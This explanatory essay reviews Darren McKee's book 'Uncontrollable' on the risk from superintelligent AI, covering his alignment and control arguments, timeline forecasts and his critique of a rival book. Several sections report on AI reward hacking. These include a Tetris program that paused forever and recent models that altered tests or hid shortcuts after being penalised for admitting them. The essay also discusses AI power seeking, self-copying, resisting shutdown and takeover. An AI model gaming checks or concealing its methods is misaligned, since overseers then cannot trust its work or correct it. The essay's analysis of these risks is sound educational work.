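# Darren McKee's "Uncontrollable" and the case that superintelligent AI is a danger

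## Who Darren McKee is and why he wrote the book

Darren McKee is a Canadian policy adviser, podcast host and author. In November 2023 he released *Uncontrollable: The Threat of Artificial Superintelligence and the Race to Save the World*, an introduction to the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) for readers with no background in science. He argues that AI is improving quickly, that people may be unable to make very capable systems do what people want or to stop systems that don't, and that governments and citizens should act before anyone knows how large the danger is.

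McKee is a generalist who had worked in policy for over 17 years by January 2026, according to SGEM (2026), the Skeptics' Guide to Emergency Medicine, a medical podcast he appeared on. In *Darren McKee*, his profile at the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds science, he lists science and technology, behavioural science and foresight (the study of plausible futures) among the subjects he has worked on. He has master's degrees in experimental psychology and public administration, and he has advised AIGS Canada, an AI safety advocacy network.

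He also co-wrote a chapter on AI and autonomy for *Westworld Psychology*, a collection of essays about the television series in which a theme park's robots turn on its guests. McKee dates the chapter to 2021, but this appears to be a mistake. Sterling published the collection in November 2018, and Erickson and Weatherford (2018) give that year for their own contribution to it. If the 2018 date is right, McKee was writing about AI four years before ChatGPT made it a popular subject.

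Neither of McKee's degrees is in computer science. A reader commenting on Doppler's *New beginner-friendly book on AI risk and safety*, a launch notice on a Canadian local news site, complained that McKee had no technical background in AI or in any science. That is unfair to an experimental psychologist, but it seems right about AI, judging by his published biographies. This matters less because his arguments are mostly other people's and can be judged without relying on his expertise. He does not present them as his own discoveries, and he told people who already followed the subject that they would probably find little new in the book.

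### The book

In *Announcing New Beginner-friendly Book on AI Safety and Risk*, McKee (2023) wrote that there were plenty of posts, podcasts and articles on AI safety, but no up-to-date book entirely on the subject for newcomers. He hoped that readers who knew the field would pass his book to friends, relatives and policymakers. He went further in an interview with Writers N Authors, a site that interviews authors, saying that no book for a general audience dealt wholly with the risk from advanced AI. That is hard to reconcile with Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), which McKee names in the same interview as one of his most useful sources, along with Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017). Both books predate ChatGPT, so his narrower claim that there was no up-to-date book is easier to defend.

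McKee told Doppler that he wrote the book because of the disconnect between what AI systems could do and what the public understood about them. The field was changing so quickly that the book was awkward to write. He joked to friends that he was not writing about birds, which don't change much in a year.

McKee appears to have published *Uncontrollable* (2023) himself, since Audible's listing lists him as the copyright holder for both text and recording and names no publisher. The book went on sale through Amazon's national sites, and the audiobook, which he reads, had followed by December 4.

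McKee opens with the history of nuclear power, which confident skeptics dismissed shortly before it arrived, then compares the present state of AI to a smoke detector going off. The rest of the book has three parts. "What is Happening?" begins with a chapter on what human intelligence has built, which has little to do with AI, and then explains how language models and image generators work and how AI might progress beyond them. "What are the Problems?" covers six problems, which SGEM lists as exponential progress, uncertainty about timing, the alignment problem, the failure of simple rules, the gradual loss of control, and the combined risk to society. "What Can We Do?" has one chapter on institutions and another on individuals.

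McKee knowingly chose a title more alarming than the text. In Clearer Thinking's *We can't mitigate AI risks we've never imagined* (2023), a podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg, he said he could have put a question mark after "Uncontrollable" but wanted to convey how severe the problem was. He also pointed to the word "threat" in the subtitle, which stops short of a prediction. When a reader of his announcement raised the matter, he replied that the heads of the leading AI companies believed their product could lead to extinction. He found this alarming, and the cover reflects that.

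### The terms

AI is software that does things that used to take human intelligence, such as writing, recognising faces or playing chess. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) would do most intellectual tasks about as well as a person. *Artificial superintelligence* (ASI) would be more capable than people at intellectual work. These terms all describe ability, and none requires a mind that feels anything. McKee spends about a paragraph on consciousness, because a virus does plenty of harm without it. He also sets aside the question of whether AI systems "really" have goals, since acting as if they do is enough for his purposes.

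An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future, such as survival under a tyranny that people could never overthrow.

Most of McKee's argument depends on two further terms, *alignment* and *control*. He uses *alignment* to mean whether an AI does what we want in the way we want, and *control* to mean whether we can stop it if it doesn't. Some writers treat these as one problem. McKee told Greenberg that he separated them mainly for ease of communication, since a single chapter on both would have been unwieldy. He admits that the line between them is blurry, because an AI that manipulates people or copies itself to other machines is a failure of both.

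Still, the division helps clarify the argument. If people can reliably switch off a misaligned system, it can do only limited damage, and if a system is aligned, nobody needs to switch it off. Catastrophe therefore requires both alignment and control to fail, and McKee adds that slower progress would make each easier to fix. He has to show that both are in doubt, while a critic needs to defend only one.

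Greenberg raised a case that this scheme handles less well. Suppose a company used a billion very smart AIs to run the world, and they did exactly what it told them. From the company's point of view, alignment and control would both have succeeded, but the outcome could still be dreadful. McKee agreed that this worried him. He treats it as part of alignment, as a question of whose values the system should follow, and describes it as a second huge problem that would remain after engineers had solved the technical one. That seems to fit his definitions only if "we" means humanity at large rather than whoever owns the AI.

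### How a skeptic came to the subject

McKee is a slightly surprising person to have written this book, because he also hosts a podcast that examines dubious claims, and the claim that computers might wipe out humanity sounds like one of them. The podcast, The Reality Check, grew out of a local critical-thinking group and dates from 2008. In The Reality Check's *About*, the hosts say they probe popular myths and use science to examine dubious claims. A typical episode asks whether poinsettias are poisonous or whether dire wolves are really back.

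AI went from an occasional topic to McKee's main one in about a year, judging by the episode dates in My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast The Reality Check*. In July 2022 the hosts discussed a claim that Google's chatbot LaMDA had become sentient, and in December they discussed ChatGPT. In January 2023 McKee argued that the Three Laws of Robotics, which govern the robots in Isaac Asimov's fiction, seem reasonable but are flawed. The same argument became a chapter of the book. The next month he and his co-hosts spent most of an hour with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, discussing the threat of advanced AI. That August McKee asked whether people would make good pets for a superintelligence. In November, days before the book came out, he and Adam Gardner interviewed Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, about why advanced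 systems could be harmful and whether releasing powerful models openly was a risk.

Two episodes from the summer of 2023 show the kind of evidence that moved him. In The Reality Check's *Uncertainty And AI Risk + Spot The Fake*, from June, he asked how to approach such an uncertain subject reasonably. His sources were a 2022 survey of AI researchers, a BBC report that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work, the Center for AI Safety's public statement on extinction risk, remarks by the head of the United Nations, and a CNN story that 42% of chief executives thought AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years. Nearly all of this is testimony, and its quality is uneven. Researchers know the systems but aren't necessarily good at predicting their effects on the world, and chief executives in general may lack both the knowledge and the ability to predict. McKee grants that none of these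 signals is definitive and that one has to piece them together.

People who hear AI researchers warn about superintelligent AI may also ask why those researchers keep going to work if they truly believe the danger is real. McKee devoted a segment to this question in July, in The Reality Check's *Are Fingerprints Really Unique?*, drawing on an essay by Daniel Eth, who held that they have several reasons. It was a good question for him to take on, because a warning is less convincing when the person giving it doesn't act on it.

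He has kept debunking since. In 2025 he reviewed a study on whether chatbots make their users less intelligent and criticized the press coverage. In The Reality Check's *Does Moltbook AI Matter? + Family Feud Surveys* (2026), he tried to separate fact from fiction about Moltbook, a platform where AI agents talk to one another. The show also released his book's introduction as a bonus episode in December 2025, with a note calling AI safety ["still underrated yet imperative"]. So he appears to regard hype about AI and danger from AI as separate questions, and to think a skeptic should examine both.

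### "I can't imagine it, so it can't happen"

McKee thinks sensible people dismiss the danger because of a fallacy that skeptics know well, the *argument from personal incredulity*, in which someone can't picture an event and concludes that it won't happen. Hardly anyone reasons this way out loud, but McKee thinks people do it by default when they judge a possibility by how readily it comes to mind and never check. He thinks they are especially likely to make this mistake about AI because it is less definite than a fire or an asteroid, a "vague, amorphous blob" as he told Greenberg, and because it changes faster than people are used to picturing.

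His main example is *The World in 2020*, *The Economist*'s preview of the year ahead, which he asks readers to imagine reading in December 2019. Professionals whose job is to anticipate political, economic and technological events wrote it, but by McKee's account it does not mention a pandemic. Within about three months, one had upended the world.

The example is a good argument against complacency, but it gives limited support to a claim about superintelligence. The magazine went to press before doctors had identified COVID-19, so the editors could only have mentioned the general risk of a pandemic. As McKee himself says, epidemiologists had long called that a matter of when rather than if. They could say so because there had been pandemics before, whereas McKee calls superintelligence "literally unprecedented".

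He has a related answer to the complaint that all this sounds like science fiction. Recorded music and rockets would also have sounded like science fiction to almost everyone who has ever lived. In 1903 *The New York Times* put human flight one million to ten million years away, and the Wright brothers flew about two months later. In 1901 one of the brothers had himself guessed it would take fifty years. These examples show only that an idea can sound absurd and still turn out to be right, because people remember the Wrights for having succeeded and forget the many absurd-sounding inventions that never arrived. The Reality Check had covered this error, survivorship bias, in a 2022 segment on why there seem to be no ugly old buildings.

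### Foresight and forecasting

Every year, McKee's podcast co-hosts made predictions for the next twelve months and scored their previous ones to highlight "the futility of 'predictions'". They retired the segment in January 2024, after reviewing their poor results one last time. McKee defends writing a book about machines that don't exist yet on the grounds that prediction is only one way to think about the future.

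*Forecasting* puts a probability on a specific event, such as rain tomorrow (say, 80%) or the arrival of AGI by a certain date. It works best with a long record of past cases, like those insurers use to price policies. McKee says everyone is "kind of guessing" about advanced AI, though some guesses are better than others. *Foresight*, which he practised for a time as an analyst, means exploring several plausible futures without first deciding which is most likely. Practitioners sort futures into possible, plausible, probable, preferred and preventable ones.

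In one exercise, people assume that AGI will arrive in ten years and work backwards, asking what must have happened along the way and what people should have done to prepare. They then repeat the exercise for twenty and thirty years. Another exercise works forwards through successive effects. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E appeared, an analyst might have noted that more people would make pictures, then that artists might lose work, and then what would follow from that. The aim is to bring out assumptions that people didn't know they had.

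In his favourite illustration, McKee asks readers to imagine themselves in 2006, when the United States was imprisoning thousands of people each year over marijuana. They are told that within 15 years a government will give the drug away to persuade people to get vaccinated during a pandemic. This sounds ridiculous, but McKee says it happened in Washington State. (The state's regulator let licensed shops give a free joint to adults who got vaccinated at the shop.) He then imagines people in the 2030s being given free mushrooms to download antivirus software during a worldwide cyberattack, and asks why that isn't plausible.

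A skeptic can answer that McKee picked the marijuana story after it came true. Anyone who had written down a thousand equally odd predictions in 2006 would have been wrong about nearly all of them, and the one about mushrooms will probably fail too. An event can be imaginable without being likely. Greenberg raised two versions of this objection. First, a vivid scenario is almost certainly wrong in its details, because each added detail is one more thing that has to happen. Second, foresight produces scenarios far faster than anyone can assign probabilities to them. McKee accepted the first point and only partly answered the second, saying that we can look at history and trend lines but must accept that foresight "doesn't lead to obvious policy recommendations". He even volunteered that, to an open mind, "very little ends up not being plausible", in which case calling an AI catastrophe plausible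 tells us very little.

The economist Tyler Cowen has made the skeptical case in stronger terms. Scott Alexander quotes him in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. Cowen argues that all the possibilities are distant, and that the fact that AI catastrophe is on a par with the others "simply should not impress you very much". Alexander, who put the existential risk from AI at 33%, replies that not knowing what will happen is no reason to expect that things will be fine.

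McKee sides with Alexander and adds that someone who claims to be agnostic and does nothing is in practice acting like someone who thinks nothing needs doing. Greenberg objected that doing nothing is often a sensible default because nobody can attend to every problem, and McKee agreed that this was fair. He still argues that even a danger 10 or 20 years off calls for work now, because societies usually take years or decades to organise against a threat. He also thinks a one to ten percent chance of great harm should affect how people prepare.

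The argument is strong if the chance really is that high, but if it is one in a million, the same reasoning would commit governments to preparing for every disaster anyone can describe. We can't tell which is true from foresight or a list of past surprises, so McKee needs reasons specific to AI: how fast it is improving, how poorly its makers understand it, and why people might fail to stop it.

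## The argument that superintelligence could escape human control

McKee's argument starts with what human intelligence has achieved. He often points out that no other species has baked cookies, let alone built a computer. People can do both because they can work out how the world behaves and change it to suit themselves. If AI became better at this than people, it could gain the same sort of power. The rest of his case concerns how fast AI is improving and whether people could align or control it.

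### Why intelligence would give AI power

When Greenberg asked on Clearer Thinking what makes AI unlike earlier dangers, McKee named its speed, capability and insight. He uses "insight" to mean noticing things that people have missed. For example, researchers had recently shown that Wi-Fi signals can reveal where people are in a room and how they are moving, though the signals had been there for years before anybody thought to use them this way. A more insightful system might find many more such techniques, and people can't easily protect themselves against a technique they have never heard of.

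McKee doesn't feel obliged to say exactly how an AI would beat us. If he played the best chess program, he would certainly lose, though he couldn't predict the moves. He admits that this argument doesn't satisfy everyone, and I think the doubters have a point.

Unlike a chess player, who starts with the same pieces as the opponent and can see the whole board, a superintelligence would start with no factories or army, depend on people for its electricity, and often have to guess. It would need to turn its intelligence into power, which would give people chances to interfere. McKee's best reply, in his account of control, is that people will hand over much of that power themselves.

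McKee also thinks AI's abilities are growing worryingly fast. According to The Charlatan, Carleton University's student newspaper, he includes graphs comparing AI with people on test scores and reading handwriting. Such graphs give some warning, but only about abilities that somebody thought to measure. Developers trained language models to continue text from the internet, then found they could also solve simple maths problems and write some code. Models trained mainly on English turned out to handle many other languages. Greenberg therefore worried that tests which worked on one generation of AI might fail on the next, just when they mattered most. McKee agreed and said such leaps were, in a way, why he had written the book.

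### Alignment: Asimov's laws and a game of Tetris

Many newcomers suggest simply giving AI good rules, so McKee begins with the most famous ones, Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. Under these laws, a robot must not harm a human or let one come to harm through inaction. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with this First Law, and protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the first two.

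McKee calls Asimov's laws of robotics "not even remotely viable". One problem is the word "harm". A surgeon has to cut a patient open to remove a tumour, so McKee asks whether a robot bound by the First Law could operate. The law's ban on allowing harm through inaction causes more trouble. Peter McCluskey, who reviewed *Uncontrollable* on his blog in January 2025, writes that AIs that took it seriously would move most of society's resources from things like beer, skiing and fancy churches to curing cancer and depression. Ordering them to stop wouldn't help, because the laws rank obedience below preventing harm.

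McCluskey would rank obedience first among Asimov's laws. That would let people stop a robot, but the robot would also obey an order to hurt someone, which Asimov's ranking forbids. This rather supports McKee's view that simple rules don't work, since fixing one problem creates another.

His other example is a program that played Tetris, in which the player stacks falling blocks and loses when they reach the top. As McKee tells it, the program's task was to avoid losing, so it paused the game forever. Hardly any human player would call this success, but the task didn't rule it out. Researchers call this *reward hacking*: scoring well on the measure of a task without achieving its purpose. McKee says that people don't expect machines to behave "like lawyers looking for loopholes", though they often do.

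The Tetris program that paused its game to avoid losing did no harm, but it shows that a machine can satisfy an instruction while defeating its purpose. McKee's chapter on alignment also covers misuse and *power seeking*, in which an AI might manipulate people, make money for itself or copy itself to other machines. The Tetris example doesn't show that a more capable machine would seek power, which needs separate evidence.

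### Control: why people might not switch it off

If an AI misbehaves, the obvious answer is to turn it off. McKee thinks this could fail in two stages.

At first, AI won't have to trick or overpower anyone, because people won't want to restrict it. It will be useful and often delightful, and companies will make money by building it into office software, personal assistants and military systems. McCluskey adds that armed forces may feel they have to give up some control, because a military that waits for human approval will react too slowly to compete with an automated one.

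People may later want to switch AI off but find it too disruptive, because businesses and governments will have reorganised themselves around it, as people have around their phones. McKee's main comparison is with the internet. Hospitals, city services and global commerce depend on it, and it has no off switch. To shut it down, countries and companies would have to agree on when to do so and then act quickly, which he finds very implausible. They also have a good reason not to build a switch, since it would be an ideal target for terrorists. A shutdown would be technically difficult too, because the internet keeps working when one part fails. An advanced AI might likewise run on many servers in many countries.

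Greenberg pointed out that the internet isn't trying to stop anyone from switching it off, whereas an AI agent might be. McKee agreed and said this should make people more concerned. The comparison with the internet explains why people might hesitate to switch off an AI, but not how a system that pursues goals would respond if they tried.

McKee's comparison with the internet is also too pessimistic for some AI systems. Nobody owns the internet, but a company that keeps its model on its own computers can withdraw it, and AI companies regularly retire old models. Withdrawing a model is much harder once the company has released it for anyone to download, or once the model can copy itself elsewhere.

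### Why solving one part would help with the rest

Because several things have to go wrong together, McKee told Greenberg that "if you solve any major one plank, you kind of address the other ones". Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that ASI arrives in some period, a 0.4 chance that it is misaligned if it arrives, and a 0.5 chance that people can't control it if it is misaligned. The chance of all three is:

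0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10

If researchers halve the chance of misalignment to 0.2, the total also halves, to 0.05. Halving either of the other numbers would have the same effect, so someone who has given up on alignment research could do as much good by improving control or buying time.

The factors aren't independent, however. A misaligned AI may resist control, so the last number has to be the chance of losing control of a misaligned system. If people would lose control of half of all ASIs but 80% of misaligned ones, the correct product is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.16. The dependence between the factors can also lower the risk. A delay that cut the chance of ASI arriving in the period to 0.25 would give researchers more time, which might cut the other two numbers to 0.3 and 0.4. The product would then be 0.03, compared with 0.05 from halving one number alone.

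There may also be more than one ASI. In the original example, each has a 0.2 chance of being both misaligned and uncontrollable. If five companies each built one, and their failures were independent, there would be a 67% chance of at least one such failure. The real figure would probably be lower because companies copy each other's methods, but one careful company still can't solve the problem for everybody.

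Finally, losing control of an AI might not lead to human extinction. If it had a 0.3 chance of doing so, the original 0.10 chance of losing control would imply a 0.03 chance of extinction.

### Is doing nothing a neutral choice?

Nobody knows the real values of these numbers, but McKee thinks people still have to take a side, because doing nothing amounts to siding with those who see no danger. He calls this an "unfortunate forced move by the world" and compares it to the economists' idea of revealed preferences, in which what people do counts for more than what they say. He adds that he isn't completely confident in the argument.

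McKee is right that inaction has consequences, but this doesn't tell us which action to take. By the same reasoning, a government that banned advanced AI because it was unsure would be siding with those convinced of disaster. McKee needs another reason to favor caution, and he offers one by asking whether we would rather be overprepared or underprepared.

The neutrality argument works well for modest precautions but much less well for drastic ones, because it depends on what we give up to prepare. More safety research would cost little compared with a catastrophe, even an unlikely one. Delaying AI for decades might do great harm if AI would otherwise have cured diseases. McCluskey notes that even a 1% chance of AI adding centuries to our lives could be worth a lot to someone who expects to die within a few years.

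### How soon?

McKee has separate chapters on when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. This is sensible, because someone can expect very capable AI soon and still think it will be harmless.

McKee's dates are harder to interpret because his definition of ASI shifts. According to McCluskey, McKee first describes it as "more intelligent than most of us" and later as AI that "can complete any intellectual task at an expert human level or above". Both are weaker than the usual definition, and a bright student could meet the first without posing any threat to civilisation. Even so, McCluskey thinks McKee makes it clear that he means something that might be powerful enough to destroy the world.

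Early in the book, McKee predicts ASI in 10 years, around 2033. After giving the expert-level definition, he says it might take 10 years or 30, which extends the range to about 2053. McCluskey is fairly relaxed about this, since experts were just as uncertain. While writing the book, McKee said in a LessWrong comment that he had "underestimated timelines", apparently meaning that AI was arriving sooner than he had expected.

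Ten years was a bold guess compared with researchers' forecasts. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reported a combined forecast of a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2059. McKee's guess was closer to the forecast on the site Metaculus, which he told Greenberg was for AGI by about 2030 or earlier.

By November 2026, some forecasters expected it much sooner than he had. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their main evidence came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. METR guessed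 that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would match or exceed top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027. That is close to McKee's definition of expert-level AI, so if it happens by then, his 10-year guess will have been about six years too late.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks forecasts of superintelligence by that year are probably wrong. METR's estimate concerns the automation of AI research, and Tadepalli argues that it can't show how quickly better AI researchers would produce AI that excels at everything else. Producing such AI might require data from other fields, which could be slow to collect. He also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains much of Anthropic's acceleration.

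These forecasts can also change quickly. In January 2026, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors had set 2034 as their new horizon for superintelligence, almost exactly McKee's 10-year date. Kokotajlo also worked on the November forecast, so his view moved by several years in ten months. McKee's 10 years now looks reasonable or even cautious, and his 30 looks slow, but none of these dates is settled.

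### How likely is catastrophe?

The Charlatan quotes McKee's book as giving a "10 percent chance" of human extinction from advanced AI, and connects the figure with experts' risk assessments. McKee therefore appears to have taken the figure from experts rather than calculated it himself.

A likely source is AI Impacts' 2022 survey, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, since McKee has cited surveys by Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that humans would fail to control AI and that this would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. If this is McKee's source, "human extinction" is too narrow, because the question also covered futures in which people survive.

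The survey's answers were also inconsistent. When the question was about AI causing such an outcome for any reason, the median answer was only 5%, lower than the 10% for loss of control, which is just one of the possible reasons. This suggests that the answers depended heavily on the wording, and that the 10% is a rough sign of concern rather than a measurement. The concern was widespread, though, with 48% of respondents giving at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

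McKee also gave his p(doom), the probability he assigns to superintelligence proving catastrophic, in London Futurists' *What is your p(doom)?* (2024). The episode description mentions this probability and his date for a 50% chance of ASI, but doesn't state either one.

### McCluskey's objections

McCluskey agrees with McKee that AI is dangerous, but he thinks the chapter on Asimov is out of date. He used to worry that developers would have to program rules into an AI before it was clever enough to understand them. He says current models understand the Three Laws better than 90% of people do. They can distinguish surgery from assault, for example. He adds that developers can still at least partly change the models' goals.

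He is right about understanding, but the evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that understanding isn't enough. Developers and outside testers repeatedly caught models gaming their training and tests. Asked to write a program that passed certain checks, some models altered the checks or wrote code that produced the expected answers without doing the work. Some described the trick in their written reasoning first, and some could explain afterwards that it wasn't what the user wanted. When developers penalised models for writing about such shortcuts, some stopped mentioning them but kept taking them.

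McKee's Tetris example fits recent models better than his surgery example does, though the Tetris program did not know what the game was for, while recent models often know what people want and still do something else that earns a higher score. McCluskey partly anticipated this when he wondered how thoroughly developers could replace a model's original goal of predicting text, and whether companies would care enough to resolve the conflicts between its goals.

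McCluskey also complains that McKee doesn't fully explain why misalignment would lead to extinction. Judging by the book alone, he would expect a large risk of something like the film *WALL-E*, in which machines keep people safe, comfortable and rather useless, and would be confused about why so many experts were talking about everyone dying.

The evidence that AI models cheat does not show that they would kill anyone, or that they could. Faking a test result shows that a model can be misaligned, and hiding the trick shows that it may be hard to supervise. Lawfare raises the same problem in its review of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where it asks whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

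McKee can partly avoid the objection by claiming less. An existential risk need not involve extinction, so a comfortable captivity that people could never escape might qualify. McCluskey thinks it is mostly appropriate for McKee to leave open whether AIs would treat us like pets or as humans treated the Neanderthals, because few upcoming decisions depend on the answer. After reading the book and rethinking the subject, McCluskey lowered his estimate of the chance of human extinction this century from 15% to 12%, and raised his estimate for a safe but disappointing future to 10%.

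## How McKee explains AI risk to the public, and how the book was received

McCluskey guessed that McKee skipped one hard question about alignment because the answer would have been more technical than he wanted. That seems right, since McKee was writing for people who "aren't even sure what AI is" and gave up some precision to reach them.

### Cookies, pizza and phones

McKee thinks most of the ideas behind AI safety have little to do with AI. People respond to incentives, rivals race each other, and everyone has to make decisions without knowing what will happen. He told Greenberg on Clearer Thinking that when he met a technical worry, he therefore tried to extract the general idea and put it at the front of a chapter in everyday terms. He looked for things almost everyone has experienced, such as food, music and childhood.

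He also cut technical vocabulary. The book never mentions the "orthogonality thesis" (the claim that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal) or Bayesian probability by name. He explains probability with weather forecasts, because that is where most people encounter it. He dropped the academic habit of listing what one isn't saying. He then tried his examples on different people and asked acquaintances who knew nothing about AI safety to look at the book.

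Each chapter opens with a short overview and ends with "key messages", four to eight bullet points modelled on the ones in Tegmark's *Life 3.0*. McKee reasoned that people put books down for weeks and forget what they thought was important. The most technical passage explains how image generators work. He kept it because he thought readers needed some reason to believe that nobody fully understands these systems, beyond being told so.

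McKee introduces the power of intelligence with the example of baking cookies, which no other animal can do. The example is memorable, and The Charlatan's reviewer opened with it, but took McKee to be drawing a clear distinction between human intelligence and AI. That is nearly the opposite of his point, which is that whatever lets people bake cookies could let a machine do things that people can't. This is only one reader, but the misreading shows the risk of starting so far from the subject.

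His comparison with childhood comes closer to describing superintelligence. A four-year-old can't imagine what she will be able to do at thirty, so McKee says that in a way you are your own superintelligence. Adult readers have been both the child and the adult. The comparison is more comforting than he probably intended, because the child grows into the adult, and adults mostly look after children.

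McKee uses the example of four friends ordering a pizza to raise the question of whose values an AI should follow. One wants pepperoni, another wants no meat, a third wants cheese on only half and a fourth wants a Hawaiian, and they haven't yet agreed on where to order from. If four friends can't settle this, a whole society will struggle to agree on ethics. The example leaves out the technical half of alignment, because the restaurant will make whatever the friends order, whereas nobody can yet be sure that an AI will do what it is asked.

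To explain control, McKee asks how much control you have over your phone. You chose it and you decide when to use it, but you could hardly live without one, use one without accepting the user agreements, or do much with it offline. The example explains well how people become dependent on something they willingly adopted. As McCluskey notes, however, the control people give up over their phones goes to the companies that make them. A reader could therefore finish the chapter worried about companies such as Apple rather than about a machine that nobody controls.

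McKee uses food poisoning to introduce the idea of risk. The example is useful because people already take precautions against food poisoning without knowing whether a particular meal is bad. But most people have had food poisoning and recovered, and doctors know roughly how common it is, while people have no such experience of superintelligence and no similar data on its risk.

### Tidying up before guests arrive

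McKee's most useful analogy is probably the one for reward hacking. You have guests coming, so you vacuum and dust. Then you notice you're running out of time and stuff whatever is left into a drawer or closet, so that your home looks clean but isn't.

To see why this happens, suppose it takes an hour to put everything away properly and ten minutes to stuff it in the closet, and the guests will see only the living room. Both methods earn the same compliments, so someone who cares only about compliments will always use the closet. If the guests start checking the closet, that person will hide the clutter under the bed instead, much as some AI models stopped admitting to shortcuts once developers penalised the admissions.

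The analogy misleads because the host who wants a clean home is also the one who cheats, and so knows where the mess is. In AI, the developer wants the task done and the model finds the shortcut, so the person who cares about the result may not know anything is wrong. A closer analogy would be a cleaner who is paid according to how the living room looks and hides the mess in a closet the owner never opens.

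It also suggests that whoever cheats knows it is doing something wrong. That is often true of recent models, but it wasn't true of the Tetris program. Training rewards whatever scores well, so a system can learn a shortcut that defeats the purpose of a task without having any concept of that purpose.

The bigger problem is that someone who had read only the closet example could reasonably conclude that reward hacking is just a nuisance. A full closet does no harm, and everybody knows the trick. Researchers worry more about tricks nobody has thought of, in systems people rely on.

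### Why the book has no catastrophe story

People who hear that AI could be catastrophic tend to ask how it would happen, but *Uncontrollable* has no detailed scenario. McKee told Greenberg that he sympathises with people who want one, because they need something concrete, and telling them that a superintelligence could do anything doesn't help much. But he thinks adding detail makes a story more convincing but less likely to come true. Critics can then pick out one implausible step and dismiss the whole danger.

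Suppose a story has six steps, each 80% likely if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. With twelve such steps it falls to about 7%, yet the longer version may well feel more plausible because it explains more. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

Refuting one story only slightly weakens the general claim. If there were twenty mutually exclusive routes to catastrophe, each with a 0.5% chance, the total would be 10%, and ruling one out would leave 9.5%. A skeptic can fairly reply that someone should be able to describe at least one route that holds up under questioning, and that if nobody can, the total should be lower.

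Fiction doesn't solve the problem either. McKee has noticed that some people accept the danger because they saw *The Terminator*, while others dismiss it for the same reason. He deliberately kept robot heads and glowing eyes off the cover of *Uncontrollable*, since an AI doesn't need a robot body to be dangerous.

McKee seems to think a good scenario would be useful, because by 2025 he was hoping somebody else would write one he could point to. He wanted something closer to a foresight exercise than a novel. It would start with real events, extend them to likely events in the near future, and then give a range of outcomes. That would be more honest than a single story, but harder to remember.

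### His criticism of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

McKee had hoped to find this scenario in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares. He reviewed the book on September 18, 2025, and thought it decent but not excellent. He wrote that he had really wanted it to replace his own book as the one to give interested newcomers, but that it wasn't good enough.

When McKee reviewed a competing book, he declared his conflict of interest and said he thinks *Uncontrollable* is the better introduction for people without a science background. He explained that he raised the matter because many of the people he wants to reach read only a couple of non-fiction books a year and are unlikely to read two about AI, so it matters which one they choose.

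McKee's main complaint is that the book is too short for its claim. The audiobook lasts a little over six hours, against more than ten for *Uncontrollable*, and he thinks the title's claim that everyone will die needs a great deal of argument. Yudkowsky and Soares write that it might help if more people understood how frightened the experts are. McKee agrees, and can't see why they spend so little space explaining it. They moved many of their answers to objections online, linked by a QR code at the end of each chapter. He expects that most readers won't use the codes and that listeners are even less likely to.

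Some commenters apparently thought a longer book would lose readers. McKee strongly disagreed that 20% more length would mean 20% fewer readers, and expected hardly any change. He was willing to settle for 15% more, to keep the book under 300 pages. Neither side seems to have had any data. McKee's own book doesn't help his case much, because The Charlatan's reviewer found it unnecessarily repetitive at times, which the reviewer blamed on its key messages.

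McKee also disliked most of the parables that open the chapters. Several involve aliens, and he found the dialogue forced. He thinks real examples work better, and he wanted more like the book's account of leaded petrol. He did like its comparison with evolution, in which people evolved desires for sugar and sex but then invented artificial sweeteners and birth control. But he thinks most people don't understand evolution well enough for this to help without more explanation, especially when the book moves on to sexual selection.

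The scenario in the middle of the book disappointed one reader because it reads like science fiction, and too many people already think of AI risk that way. He criticized the proposal to halt AI development more harshly.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, liked much of what McKee disliked. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), he called IABIED's first two parts the best available explanation of the basic case for a general audience. Those parts explain what neural networks are, why powerful AIs might be misaligned, and how one might take over. Shlegeris thought the takeover story was solid, enjoyed the writing throughout, and found the audiobook narrator's reading of the parables hilarious. He thought the last part was "pretty bad" and suggested skipping it.

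Shlegeris does share McKee's complaint that the argument has gaps. Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes limit their claim to superintelligence built with today's techniques, and sometimes drop the limit. Shlegeris points out that superintelligence may arrive only after years of living with weaker but still powerful AI, which would give researchers much more practice at dealing with systems that misbehave. He thinks this could make a large difference, and that Yudkowsky and Soares's book has almost nothing on it.

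Shlegeris wrote that he didn't know of any resource for laypeople half as good as the newer book, but he never mentioned *Uncontrollable*, so his praise doesn't show which of the two is better. McKee suspected that some people were rallying around the newer book because they didn't know there was an alternative. Shlegeris admits that he isn't very good at predicting how laypeople will respond, and McKee says he can't tell whether he has a trained sense of what newcomers understand or simply different tastes. Both men already accept that AI is dangerous and are guessing what would convince somebody who doesn't. McKee asked for someone other than himself to compare the books, and offered a free copy of his to anyone who couldn't afford it.

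### Whether to start with extinction

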